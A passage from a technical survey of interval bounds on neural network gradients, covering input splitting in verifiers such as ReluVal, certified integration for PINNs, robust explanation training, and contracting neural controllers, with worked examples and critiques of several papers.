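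$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_1} \in [-2,-1], \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_2} \in [0,1],$$

which are the exact ranges. In the upper half, IBP bounds the same pre-activation by $[-3,2]$. The neuron is still unstable, and the gradient bounds remain $[-3,-1]$ and $[0,3]$. The bounds for the whole box have not improved yet, but the gradient's range is now known exactly on half of it.

More cuts shrink the region where the bounds are loose. Dividing both axes into $N$ equal parts gives $N^2$ squares of side $h = 2/N$. IBP then shows that the layer-2 neuron is inactive in every square outside the top row, which covers a fraction $1/N$ of the box.

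However, the bounds for the top left square never improve. The square's pre-activation intervals are $[-h,h]$ for the first neuron of layer 1 and $[-2h,h]$ for the first neuron of layer 2. Both neurons stay unstable however small the square is, so the forward rule still returns $[-3,-1]$ and $[0,3]$ there. Using more squares therefore doesn't improve the bounds for the whole box.

This happens because ReLU's slope jumps at zero, and both neurons have pre-activation zero at the corner $(-1,1)$. Smooth activation functions avoid the problem. For example, tanh's second derivative is at most 0.77 in absolute value, so its slope interval is at most 0.77 times as wide as the pre-activation interval. The gradient bounds therefore converge to the true range as the pieces shrink.

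### Inclusion isotonicity

Splitting relies on inclusion isotonicity, the property that shrinking a box never widens its bounds. If $F(K)$ stands for the bounds on a box $K$, then

$$K' \subseteq K \quad\text{implies}\quad F(K') \subseteq F(K).$$

The bounds on the pieces, taken together, are therefore never looser than the bound on the original box.

The property also gives a short proof of soundness. A single input $x$ in $K$ is a box of width zero, on which interval arithmetic returns the exact value $f(x)$. Since that box lies inside $K$, $f(x)$ lies in $F(K)$. This result is the Fundamental Theorem of Interval Analysis, which *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* applies to a network's values, Jacobian and second derivatives.

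The forward and backward rules with IBP have this property, but linear relaxations can lack it because they choose different lines for different boxes. For example, the function $\max(0,z) - \tfrac12 z$ is never negative. Fast-Lin's lower line for $\max(0,z)$ has slope $\overline z/(\overline z - \underline z)$. On $[-1,1]$ that slope is $\tfrac12$, and the lower bound is $\tfrac12 z - \tfrac12 z = 0$, which is exact. On the smaller interval $[-0.5,1]$ the slope is $\tfrac23$, and the lower bound falls to $-\tfrac1{12}$. A program can avoid this loss by keeping the original box's bounds and intersecting them with those of each piece.

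### How fast the bounds converge and what that costs

The usual convergence result for bounds on a network's output comes from interval analysis. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, apply it to ReLU networks. Let $w$ be the width of an interval, or the largest side of a box, and suppose that $w(F(K)) \le L\,w(K)$ for every box $K$ inside the input set $X$. If we cut every input's interval into $N$ equal parts, the combined output bounds are wider than the true range by at most

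$$\frac{2L\,w(X)}{N}.$$

Wang and colleagues expect fast convergence for stable networks because their Lipschitz constants are low. But the $L$ in this formula describes the interval calculation, and it can be much larger than the network's own constant because IBP ignores cancellation between weights. In the small network, the largest row sum of absolute weights is 2 in each layer, so $L = 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$. The network's own constant over the box is 2.

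The formula bounds the excess width on the small network by $32/N$. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.1 therefore requires $N = 320$, or 102,400 squares. Splitting each of $d$ inputs into $N$ parts makes $N^d$ boxes. (The paper's formula for the refined bound takes the union of only $N$ boxes, but these cover the input set only when $d = 1$.) With five inputs, ten parts per input make 100,000 boxes. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, cutting each input's range in two makes $2^{784}$ boxes, or about $10^{236}$.

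A uniform grid is therefore practical only when the network has few inputs. With more inputs, a program has to choose which boxes to split and along which input.

### How ReluVal chooses an input to split

ReluVal, a program by Wang and colleagues, makes this choice with gradient bounds. It checks whether a ReLU network's outputs stay within given limits over a box of inputs. It first bounds the outputs over the box. If the bounds are within the limits, the box is done. Otherwise, ReluVal runs the network at the box's midpoint to look for a violation. If it finds none, it cuts the box in half along one input and repeats the procedure on both halves. The boxes don't depend on each other, so many processor cores can check them at once.

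ReluVal bounds the outputs with symbolic intervals, which keep a linear formula in the inputs as the lower and upper bound of each neuron. It replaces these formulas with numbers where an unstable ReLU makes that necessary. The same pass records a slope interval for every neuron, and the backward rule turns those into bounds $[l_j, u_j]$ on the derivative with respect to each input $j$. The influence score of input $j$ for one output is

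$$\max(|l_j|, |u_j|)\; w(X_j),$$

where $X_j$ is that input's interval. ReluVal cuts the input with the highest score. The score is an upper bound on how much the output can change when only that input varies. For several outputs, Liu and colleagues add up the scores.

Wang and colleagues illustrate splitting with a toy steering network. Its inputs are the distance $x$ to another aircraft, between 4 and 6, and the angle $y$ of its approach, between 1 and 5. Two hidden neurons compute $2x+3y$ and $x+y$, and the output is their difference. The goal is to show that the output never exceeds 20. Both neurons are always active, so the network equals $x + 2y$ and its true range is $[6,16]$. IBP gives $[11,27] - [5,11] = [0,22]$, which is too loose to prove that the output stays at or below 20.

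The derivatives for $x$ and $y$ are 1 and 2, and their intervals have widths 2 and 4, so the scores are 2 and 8. Cutting $y$ at 3 proves the property, because the bounds on the two halves are $[2,16]$ and $[6,20]$, whereas cutting $x$ at 5 gives $[1,20]$ and $[2,21]$, which are too loose to prove it.

The score is only a heuristic, because it measures the input's possible effect and not how much a cut would tighten the bounds. On the small network, the backward rule's bounds of $[-3,-1]$ and $[0,2]$ give scores of 6 for $x_1$ and 4 for $x_2$, so ReluVal's rule would cut $x_1$ first. With IBP, cutting $x_1$ at zero leaves both unstable neurons unstable in both halves, while cutting $x_2$ makes one of them stable in the lower half.

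The pseudocode in the paper also differs from this definition. It multiplies the width by the upper bound $u_j$ alone, so an input with a large negative derivative gets a low score. For the small network, the scores are $-2$ for $x_1$ and 4 for $x_2$, so the pseudocode splits $x_2$ instead of $x_1$. Both versions are sound because the score affects only how quickly the search finishes.

### Inputs that need no splitting

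ReluVal doesn't need to split an input's interval if the derivative with respect to that input has a fixed sign over the box. The output is then smallest at one end of the interval and largest at the other, so ReluVal replaces the interval with its two endpoints. Wang and colleagues state this for derivatives that are always positive or always negative, but it also holds when the bound on the derivative reaches zero without crossing it.

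This step gave the small network's exact output range of $[0,4]$ with two evaluations, while the convergence formula requires 102,400 squares to get within 0.1 of that range. The steering network's range follows in the same way from its values at $(4,1)$ and $(6,5)$.

Fixing only some of the inputs still shrinks the grid, since each one removes a dimension. If three of five inputs have a derivative of known sign, the lower bound on the output needs a grid over only the other two, with the three fixed at the ends that make the output smallest. The upper bound needs a second grid, with the three fixed at the opposite ends. With ten parts per input, the two grids have 200 boxes in total, instead of 100,000 for a grid over all five inputs.

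This step also corrects a weakness of the influence score. For $x - x$, the derivative and the score are both zero, although interval arithmetic overestimates the range. A zero derivative has a fixed sign, so the program sets $x$ to an endpoint and gets the exact answer. Cutting the box can also make the step usable in more cases, because a derivative with an uncertain sign over the whole box may have a fixed sign on each piece.

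### What the 2018 experiments measured

Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal mainly on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds) and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. On 15 properties, ReluVal was on average 200 times as fast as the solver Reluplex, but the speedup varied widely. On one property ReluVal took 0.1 seconds and Reluplex took 43 minutes, while on another both took more than 30 hours of computation.

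The paper also reports how much ReluVal's three main techniques contributed. The depth of a final piece is the number of successive cuts that lead to it.

| Technique | Cut in average depth | Cut in running time | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic intervals | up to 49.28% | 99.99% | plain interval arithmetic with splitting |
| Influence score | 10.85% | up to 96.04% | splitting the inputs in a fixed order |
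| Monotonicity step | 0.497% | 16.91% on average | not stated separately |

A small reduction in depth can save a lot of time because each additional level of cuts can double the number of boxes. A 96% saving is a 25-fold speedup, which would require four or five fewer levels if each level doubled the number of boxes. The 96% is the best case and the 17% is an average, so the two figures don't show how the techniques compare on a typical property. ReluVal's time also includes computing the symbolic intervals, so the gains could differ in a program that bounds the output another way.

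Splitting can also show where a property fails. In one test, only the distance varied, from 400 to 10,000. ReluVal cut this range into about 262,000 pieces and showed that violations occur only above a distance of 6,402.

Results were weaker with many inputs. On an MNIST network with 784 inputs and 98.28% accuracy, ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images safe when each pixel could change by at most 1, and 721 when the limit was 2. For larger changes, the share proved safe fell quickly and more searches ran out of time.

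### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

Neurify, ReluVal's successor, splits the input set at hidden neurons. It treats the inputs that turn an unstable neuron on and those that turn it off as separate cases, and adds a third case for neurons whose linear bounds have different signs. It chooses the neuron with the largest product of gradient bound and value range, a score much like the one ReluVal uses for inputs. Liu and colleagues describe splitting at neurons as more efficient than splitting the inputs.

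In the small network, for example, the gradient changes along the diagonal $x_1 + x_2 = 0$. Cuts parallel to the axes can only approximate this diagonal with ever smaller squares, and no number of squares determines the gradient exactly at the corner $(-1,1)$. Splitting on the first neuron of layer 1 cuts exactly along the diagonal. On each side, the first pre-activation of layer 2 is a linear function that never exceeds zero, as shown earlier, so that neuron is inactive and the gradient is known exactly everywhere.

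This works because the method applies each neuron's sign as a constraint on the inputs and then recomputes the bounds on later pre-activations. Shi and colleagues' branch and bound fixes slopes without recomputing these bounds, so it could not rule out impossible cases on the same network. Splitting the inputs tightens these bounds automatically.

*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) also splits inputs but uses a different score to choose them. It compares two similar networks, such as an original and a version with rounded weights, and bounds the difference between their outputs. It also bounds the difference between their gradients, and splits the inputs that most affect the output difference.

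They give the example of $2.1x$ and $2x$ on $[-1,1]$, each followed by a ReLU. Treating the two outputs as independent bounds their difference by $[-2, 2.1]$. If the interval is split at $x = 0$, both ReLUs are inactive on the left half and active on the right. The difference is then zero on the left and $0.1x$ on the right, so its exact range is $[0, 0.1]$.

Splitting alone does not always remove such losses in practice. Paulsen and colleagues tried to prove with ReluVal that a network's outputs equal those of an identical copy, but it timed out after several hours. Their own program, which bounds the difference between the two networks neuron by neuron, took less than a second.

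### From bounds on pieces to bounds on integrals

ReluVal discards a piece as soon as it has proved the property there. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* keeps all the pieces and adds up their bounds, because it bounds integrals over the whole box. These integrals are used to define norms such as the $L^2$ norm, which is the square root of the integral of the squared output, and Sobolev norms, which also include derivatives.

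The main application is to physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which solve differential equations. A PINN learns by reducing its residual, the amount by which it fails to satisfy the equation, at sampled points. These samples can miss a narrow region where the error is large. For the ramp in the first section, the integral of the squared derivative is 1,000, but the grid of 101 points gives an estimate of zero.

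Suppose $F(K)$ bounds a function $f$ on a box $K$. The integral of $f$ over $K$ lies in $F(K)$ times the volume of $K$, so adding up the pieces gives

$$\int_X f(x)\,dx \;\in\; \sum_K F(K)\,\operatorname{vol}(K).$$

The width of the sum is a certified bound on the error, and each piece $K$ contributes $\eta_K = w(F(K))\operatorname{vol}(K)$ to it. To integrate the square of a derivative, the program squares the derivative's interval on each piece.

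A loose bound on a small piece adds little error here because it is multiplied by the piece's volume. The table shows this for the small network, with bounds on $\partial y/\partial x_1$ over the whole box and on the integral of $(\partial y/\partial x_1)^2$, computed by applying the forward rule and IBP to each square. The third column counts the squares needed if the program splits only those where the lower and upper bounds on this derivative still differ.

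| Grid | Squares | Squares with selective cutting | Bounds on the derivative | Bounds on the integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 \times 1$ | 1 | 1 | $[-3,-1]$ | $[4, 36]$ |
| $8 \times 8$ | 64 | 22 | $[-3,-1]$ | $[9.25, 11.07]$ |
| $64 \times 64$ | 4,096 | 190 | $[-3,-1]$ | $[9.90, 10.10]$ |
| Exact | | | $[-2,-1]$ | 10 |

The one bad square keeps the bounds on the derivative from ever improving, but the bounds on the integral converge to 10. Selective cutting gives the same integral bounds as the full grid. Only the squares on the diagonal need further cuts, because the derivative is constant on all the others.

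### The interval Jacobian and the refinement rule

For general networks, the backward rule bounds the first derivatives and, as an intermediate result, gives an interval matrix for the Jacobian of the tail network above each layer. The slope intervals come from pre-activation bounds on $K$, so splitting $K$ also tightens the Jacobian bounds of every tail network.

These intermediate matrices are necessary for second derivatives. For a network with one output, let $Q_l$ be the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the values of layer $l$, and let $B_l$ again be its row of first derivatives. The chain rule gives $Q_{H-1} = 0$ and

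$$Q_{l-1} = W_l^T\big(D_l\,Q_l\,D_l + \operatorname{diag}(\sigma''(z_l) \odot B_l)\big)W_l,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The first term carries the curvature of the later layers back through layer $l$. The second adds the curvature of layer $l$'s own activation functions, weighted by how strongly each neuron affects the output. Replacing every quantity with its interval bounds the second derivatives, which many differential equations contain.

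The integration algorithm, AdaQuad, repeats two steps. It first marks the pieces with the largest $\eta_K$, taking as many as it needs to cover a chosen share $\theta$ of the total error bound. This selection rule, called Dörfler marking, comes from the finite element method. It then cuts the marked pieces finely enough to reduce their combined error bound to at most a fraction $\rho$ of its old value. The unmarked pieces don't change, so after each round the total is at most

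$$1 - \theta(1-\rho)$$

times what it was. With $\theta = \rho = \tfrac12$ this factor is 0.75, and 17 rounds reduce the error bound by a factor of more than 100.

To guarantee the reduction, the bounds must tighten at a known rate as the boxes shrink. The condition, a form of Hölder continuity, is $w(F(K)) \le C\,w(K)^\gamma$ for some constant $C$ and an exponent $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, where $w(K)$ is the width of a box $K$ and $w(F(K))$ is the width of the bounds on it. The proof for the Jacobian bounds the width of a product of interval matrices, which depends on both their widths and their sizes. By inclusion isotonicity, the sizes on any piece are at most those on the whole box, so the same $C$ works for all pieces.

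The method can bound the integral of a ReLU network's values. For the derivatives, the theorem requires differentiable activation functions whose slope bounds satisfy the same condition, which excludes ReLU. Integral bounds can still converge when the theorem doesn't apply, as they do for the small network, because the squares with loose bounds cover less and less of the box as it is split further.

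ReLU networks also allow a shortcut for integrating the values. If the same neurons are on at every corner of a box, the network is linear on the whole box, and a standard formula gives the integral exactly. This test can succeed where IBP fails. For example, in most of the small network's top row of squares, it shows that the layer-2 neuron is off, while the IBP bounds leave it unstable. The test evaluates $2^d$ corners, so it is practical only for a few inputs.

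The interval Jacobian is useful even when the integral contains no derivatives. Its norm on a piece is a local Lipschitz constant, which the algorithm can use as $C$ to set how finely it cuts that piece.

### Accuracy and dimension

The experiments use networks with one or two inputs and either three hidden layers of 32 neurons each or one hidden layer of 200. They use tanh for the norms that include derivatives and ReLU for the others. In one dimension, the researchers trained 100 networks of each shape to fit a narrow peak. The gap between the upper and lower bounds dropped steeply at first, while the algorithm refined the area around the peak, and then shrank by a roughly constant factor per round, as the theory predicts. For the norms that include derivatives, the initial gap was about ten times as large for the deep networks as for the wide ones.

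In two dimensions, the target was a disc with a smooth edge. AdaQuad concentrated its cuts on the ring where the function changes for the deep network, but produced an almost even grid for the wide one. The deep tanh network needed weight decay, a penalty on large weights in training, because otherwise it fitted the disc with spikes that would have made its Sobolev norm very high. The last experiment bounded the integrated residual of a PINN on the unit square, again at about the predicted rate. The bound certifies how well the network satisfies the equation inside the square, but not how close it is to the true solution.

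For the norms with derivatives and the PINN, the researchers halved each marked box along every axis instead of using the cutting rule from their theorem, because the available Lipschitz constants are often so pessimistic that the rule would make far too many pieces. Halving doesn't guarantee the required reduction in general, but it reduced the error bounds on these networks in their measurements.

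The constant factor per round also depends on the number of inputs, $d$. Halving a box along every axis produces $2^d$ boxes: 4 for two inputs and 1,024 for ten. If the error is spread evenly over the box and the bounds tighten in proportion to its width, one more decimal digit of accuracy takes about $10^d$ times as many boxes. Adaptive cutting avoids much of this growth when the error is concentrated in a small region, as it was for the deep network's disc, but the experiments don't test whether it still helps with more inputs.

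Many differential equations in physics have at most three space dimensions and time, so a method limited to a few inputs can still be useful for them. Proofs about neural controllers also split their input sets, since many controlled systems have only a few state variables. For comparison, the paper notes that earlier rigorous integration with Taylor models, without neural networks, has worked with up to about eight variables.

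## Bounding explanations: gradient intervals in training

Many explanation methods start from the input gradient and treat a feature as important to the prediction if the derivative with respect to it is large. Such an explanation can change abruptly between nearby inputs. At $(0.51, -0.5)$, the small network has gradient $(-2, 0)$, so only $x_1$ seems to matter. At $(0.49, -0.5)$, the gradient is $(-1, 1)$, so both inputs seem equally important, although the output has only changed from 0.98 to 1.01.

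A small change to a weight can have the same effect. Raising the second weight of the first neuron from 1 to 1.03 turns that neuron off at $(0.51, -0.5)$. The gradient there becomes $(-1, 1)$, while the output rises by just 0.01.

Attackers can exploit both weaknesses. According to *Robust Explainability* (2021), they can alter an input so that its map of important features changes but the prediction does not. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* also covers attacks on the weights, some of which hide a model's discrimination from anyone who reads its explanations. The paper uses interval bounds on the gradient to limit what such attacks can achieve.

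### Certificates for an explanation

If $[L_j, U_j]$ bounds the derivative with respect to feature $j$ over all the inputs an attacker could choose, the explanation for that feature can change by at most $U_j - L_j$. The paper calls the width of the derivative's range the explanation's fragility.

An attacker may want a particular explanation $t$, and succeed if the mean squared difference between $t$ and the gradient is at most $\tau$. Moving each entry of $t$ that lies outside its interval to the nearest endpoint gives the vector within the bounds that is closest to $t$. If the mean squared difference between this vector and $t$ is more than $\tau$, the attack cannot succeed.

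For example, the backward rule bounds the small network's gradient by $[-3,-1]$ and $[0,2]$ over the whole box. Suppose the attacker's target is $(0,1)$, an explanation in which only $x_2$ matters. The closest vector within the bounds is $(-1,1)$, whose mean squared difference from the target is 0.5, so no attack succeeds when $\tau$ is below 0.5.

If the attacker just wants to change the explanation as much as possible, the certificate instead uses the end of each interval farthest from the original gradient. For an original gradient of $(-2,0)$, the bounds allow a mean squared change of up to 2.5, while the largest change that actually occurs is 1.

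### When the weights are intervals too

To cover attacks on the weights, the paper lets each weight $w$ vary between $w - \gamma|w|$ and $w + \gamma|w|$. The bounds then hold for every network with weights in these intervals. But the backward rule has to multiply two interval matrices, because both the weights and the slopes are uncertain.

Write the matrices as $A = A_c + E$ and $B = B_c + F$, where $A_c$ and $B_c$ are the centres of the intervals. The entries of $E$ and $F$ are at most the radii $A_r$ and $B_r$ in absolute value. Multiplying out gives

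$$AB = A_c B_c + A_c F + E B_c + E F,$$

so every entry of $AB$ lies within

$$|A_c|\,B_r + A_r\,|B_c| + A_r B_r$$

of the corresponding entry of $A_c B_c$.

This is sound, but it can be looser than exact interval multiplication. For $[0,1]$ times $[1,2]$, the centres are 0.5 and 1.5 and both radii are 0.5. The product has centre 0.75 and radius $0.25 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.25$, which gives $[-0.5, 2]$, while the exact result is $[0,2]$.

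The formula is loose because it bounds the three error terms separately. To reach the lower end of $-0.5$, $E$ and $F$ would both have to be negative to minimize the first two terms, but their product would have to be negative as well. For two single intervals, comparing the formula with the four endpoint products shows that the result is too wide by

$$2\min\big(a_r b_r,\; a_r |b_c|,\; |a_c|\, b_r\big).$$

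This excess is at most a third of the computed width. It is zero only if one of the intervals is a single number or is centred at zero. The paper's appendix states nearly the opposite, that the formula is exact unless one interval is centred at zero and the other is not. Neither interval in the example is centred at zero.

With ReLU, the excess can leave a derivative's sign undetermined. For an unstable neuron's slope in $[0,1]$ and a weight in $[0.975, 1.025]$, the formula bounds their product by $[-0.025, 1.025]$, but the exact product is never negative.

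The formula consists of four ordinary matrix products, which standard software computes quickly. According to the paper, exact interval multiplication would make the bounds harder to optimize during training because it uses elementwise minimums and maximums.

The paper's figure of about four forward passes of computation fits a network with fixed weights. Interval weights double the number of matrix products in each layer, so *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* gives a limit of four times the computation of a standard forward and backward pass, or roughly eight forward passes. Training takes more computation because the optimizer also has to differentiate the bounds.

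Interval weights have a further use in protecting the training process itself. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, bound every set of weights that training could produce if an attacker altered some of the examples in each batch. At every step they bound the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. If these lie in $[\Delta_L, \Delta_U]$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, the weight intervals become

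$$[\theta_L - \eta\,\Delta_U,\;\; \theta_U - \eta\,\Delta_L].$$

The parameter intervals widen by $\eta(\Delta_U - \Delta_L)$ at each training step and never shrink, so useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual. Sosnin and colleagues also find that the order of multiplication matters when both matrices are intervals, so they bound the neuron values in both directions and keep the tighter result.

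### Gradient intervals in the training loss

The gradient bounds are differentiable functions of the weights almost everywhere, so training can reduce their width. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* adds the widths to the ordinary loss, with a coefficient $\alpha$ that sets how much they count:

$$\text{loss} + \alpha \sum_j (U_j - L_j).$$

For one output of a network with fixed weights and a single hidden ReLU layer, the sum of the widths is

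$$\sum_j\; \sum_{k\ \text{unstable}} |v_k\, W_{kj}|,$$

where $W$ holds the first-layer weights and $v$ the output weights. The penalty thus shrinks the weights leading into and out of neurons that might switch. Smaller weights also narrow the pre-activation intervals, so some neurons stop being unstable and drop out of the sum.

If the sum reaches zero, the network is linear over the box. The researchers show this on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points. As they strengthen the penalty, the boundary between the classes straightens into a line.

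They then tested the method on six datasets. In the financial tests, the attacker tries to make gender one of the five most important features in an explanation. In the image tests, the target explanation is a block of pixels in a corner of the image.

| Dataset | Task | Loss of test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | predict high or low income | none found |
| German Credit | predict good or bad credit rating | none found |
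| MNIST | recognize digits | about 2% per 0.01 of training radius |
| PneumoniaMNIST | detect pneumonia in chest X-rays | 3% |
| DermaMNIST | classify skin conditions | 5% |
| BloodMNIST | classify blood disorders | 20% |

The loss of 20% is taken from the appendix's text, but a figure caption there seems to attribute it to DermaMNIST instead. In that experiment, the share of test images with a certified explanation rose from 0% to 73%.

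For the medical images, the researchers trained with $\varepsilon = \gamma = 0.01$ and tested with both at 0.025, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest change to a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Only their training method gave useful certificates. On MNIST, one fully connected network had a certificate covering every possible image, so no image could produce any of the corner explanations.

### Forbidding a network to use certain features

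A network can have stable explanations and still use the wrong features. For example, about half the benign images in ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs, contain a coloured patch, so a classifier can learn to recognize the patch instead of the lesion. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* tries to prevent such shortcuts with masks that mark the irrelevant features of each training example.

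An earlier method, called right for the right reasons (R3), penalizes the gradient with respect to the masked features at each training example. The penalty can miss a shortcut that appears only at other inputs. If $x_2$ is the masked feature in the small network, the penalty at $(0.5, 0.5)$ is zero, but $x_2$ affects the output once it falls below $-0.5$.

The new method, R4, penalizes the largest masked gradient that occurs when the masked features vary:

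$$\max_{\|\xi\| \le \varepsilon}\; \big\|\, m \odot \nabla f(x + m \odot \xi)\,\big\|,$$

where $m$ is 1 for masked features and 0 for the others. The exact maximum is intractable, so the paper approximates it in three ways. Rand-R4 samples perturbations and keeps the worst, while Adv-R4 searches for a bad one by following gradients. Both can miss the maximum. Cert-R4 uses interval bounds, which can overestimate the maximum but never miss it.

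As printed, however, all three versions compute how far the masked gradient can move from its value at $x$ rather than how large it can get. A linear network that relies entirely on a masked feature would receive no penalty, because its gradient is constant. Taking the larger absolute value in each pair of gradient bounds, as Fast-Lip does, would bound the stated objective.

The paper also claims, falsely, that a bound on the gradient bounds the second derivatives. For example, the function $\sin(1000x)/1000$ has slopes of at most 1 but second derivatives of up to 1,000. The conclusion that changing the masked features barely affects the output still holds, because integrating the derivative along a straight line proves it without second derivatives.

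The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group of test examples, in percent. For Salient ImageNet it gives a score for how much the network relies on relevant features compared with masked ones. The column for earlier methods shows the best of the four that the researchers tested.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Earlier methods | Rand-R4 | Adv-R4 | Cert-R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22.4 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
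| Decoy DERM | 48.4 | 70.8 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 78.1 |
| Decoy IMDB | 0.1 | 68.6 | 74.0 | 83.0 | not run |
| ISIC | 51.7 | 70.9 | 78.2 | 66.7 | 71.5 |
| Plant | 52.5 | 76.0 | 66.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| Salient ImageNet | 48.5 | 53.4 | 62.4 | 68.5 | not run |

The decoy datasets contain planted shortcuts. In the two image sets, the shade or colour of a small corner patch matches the label in training but not in testing. In Decoy IMDB, every positive film review in the training set begins with the word "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah". In the plant images, networks use the background instead of the leaves.

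Cert-R4 did best on three of the four datasets where the researchers ran it. On ISIC, Rand-R4 had a higher average, but results varied a lot between runs. The researchers fine-tuned larger networks, BERT for Decoy IMDB and ResNet-18 for Salient ImageNet, using only the two approximations that need less computation.

The method still worked when only 20% of the training examples had masks. Masks that were too large did the most harm because they also covered relevant features, while masks that were too small made little difference. The method can't help with a shortcut that nobody has marked, and a network may rely more on one shortcut after losing another.

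### What loose bounds do to the network

Loose bounds can still give a valid certificate, but they affect what the network learns. For the earlier example $\max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$, whose gradient is always 1, the interval bounds on $[-1,1]$ are $[0,2]$. The penalty is therefore based on a width of 2, even though the explanation never changes. Training can lower this penalty by shrinking the weights, which also shrinks the output, or by shifting the biases so that the neurons become stable. ReLU's slope intervals usually provide no training signal for shifting the biases, because they stay the same when a bias changes slightly.

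In the small network, the backward rule's interval widths add up to 4 and the true widths add up to 2, so half of the penalty comes from loose bounds. Networks trained with this penalty probably end up with smaller weights, fewer unstable neurons and more linear behaviour than they need for stable explanations.

The experiments are consistent with this, though none isolates the effect of looseness. On PneumoniaMNIST, an ordinary network resisted most attacks on its explanations, but the bounds were too loose to certify it. Some of the 3% loss of accuracy may therefore have come from tightening the bounds rather than from making the explanations more stable.

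Cert-R4 was also sensitive to the network's size. Its accuracy fell rapidly when the researchers added or removed layers, while the widths for the masked features stayed close to zero. They suspect a trade-off between accuracy and narrow widths, and suggest loosening the constraint during training. Bounds that weaken with depth make this trade-off worse, and they are why *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* could not handle large image networks such as VGG16.

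### Stable or faithful

A narrow gradient interval proves that the gradient is stable. Whether the gradient is also a faithful explanation depends on the definition of faithfulness, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) collects several. One measures how well predictions made from the explanation match the model's. Others concern whether the explanation finds every important feature, or whether it correctly marks unimportant ones.

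By the first definition, stability guarantees some faithfulness inside the box. If $v$ is the gradient at $x$, adding up the derivative along the line from $x$ to $x'$ gives

$$\big|\,f(x') - f(x) - v \cdot (x' - x)\,\big| \;\le\; \sum_j (U_j - L_j)\,|x'_j - x_j| .$$

The narrower the intervals, the better the gradient predicts what small changes to the input will do.

The guarantee holds only for inputs inside the box. If each input of the small network varies by at most 0.2 around $(0.5, 0.5)$, no neuron is unstable, so the bounds give exactly $(-2, 0)$, and the explanation that $x_2$ has no effect is stable throughout the box. But lowering $x_2$ from 0.5 to $-1$, which is outside the box, halves the output from 1 to 0.5. The certified explanation therefore misses an important feature for someone who wants to know whether $x_2$ matters at all.

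An explanation can also be stable without describing the network. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues observe in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that the least sensitive explanation is a constant one. For the small network, reporting $(-1.5, 0.5)$ at every input would be perfectly stable, but the network's gradient never takes that value.

SmoothGrad smooths an explanation by averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Tan and Tian (2023) prove in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that SmoothGrad explanations can become less faithful as they become more robust. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) measure a similar loss of faithfulness in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They point out that ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels, so a faithful explanation of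 such a network has to be jagged too.

These results don't apply directly to training with gradient intervals, because that training changes the network, and the explanation is still the network's exact gradient. Tan and Tian also prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so making a model robust also makes its explanations robust. The PneumoniaMNIST experiments are consistent with this. Training for certified predictions alone reduced the average gradient width from 10.2 to 0.026, and training on the gradient intervals reduced it by about another factor of 100.

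*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help to uncover faithful ones, since findings that hold across different interpretations are more likely to reflect the model. The evidence is mixed. In *Is your explanation stable?* (2022), a method for stabilizing explanations scored slightly lower on some of the usual measures of faithfulness but much higher on measures that allow for noise.

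*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* reports one experiment on this question, in which the researchers altered training labels in the financial datasets to bias the networks, then measured the sensitive feature's share of the total gradient. This share reflected the planted bias much more clearly with their training method than with the others. However, a network pushed towards linear behaviour may also depend more on the sensitive feature, so the explanation could look better because the network became more biased.

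On ISIC, narrow intervals for the masked features did not ensure high accuracy on the worst group. R3 had by far the narrowest, with an average width of 0.0017 compared with 0.90 for Cert-R4, but its worst-group accuracy was only 63.0%, compared with 71.5% for Cert-R4. R3's intervals for the relevant features were almost as narrow, which suggests that the network had learned little from either set of features.

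There is also no agreed test of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on indirect measures, which can disagree from one task or model to another. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the choice between them must be justified by the explanation's form, its purpose and the rules on disclosure. Its case study is the notice that tells a loan applicant why a bank refused credit. An applicant may want to know whether a much higher income would have changed the decision, and a gradient that stays the same when income varies by 1% doesn't show that.

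## Proving that a neural controller is contracting

A controller reads the state of a physical system, such as a pendulum's angle and angular velocity, and computes the force or torque to apply. If the controller is a neural network, simulations only show how the system behaves from the starting states tested. Interval bounds on the network's Jacobian can help prove that the controlled system is contracting, meaning that any two trajectories approach each other at a guaranteed exponential rate. If a contracting system has a resting state, every trajectory converges to that state.

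### The matrix inequality

Engineers call the system without its controller the plant. Suppose the state $x$ changes at the rate

$$\dot x = f(x) + B\,u(x),$$

where $f$ describes the plant's own motion, $u(x)$ is the controller's output, and the constant matrix $B$ determines which states the output pushes. The closed-loop Jacobian is $A(x) = Df(x) + B\,Du(x)$, where $D$ stands for the matrix of derivatives with respect to the state.

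Take two trajectories a tiny displacement $\delta$ apart. The displacement changes at the rate $A\delta$, and Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Neural Exponential Stabilization of Control-affine Nonlinear Systems*, derive from this that its squared length changes at the rate $\delta^T(A + A^T)\delta$. Write $P \preceq 0$ for a symmetric matrix $P$ with no positive eigenvalue, which means that $v^T P v \le 0$ for every vector $v$. If

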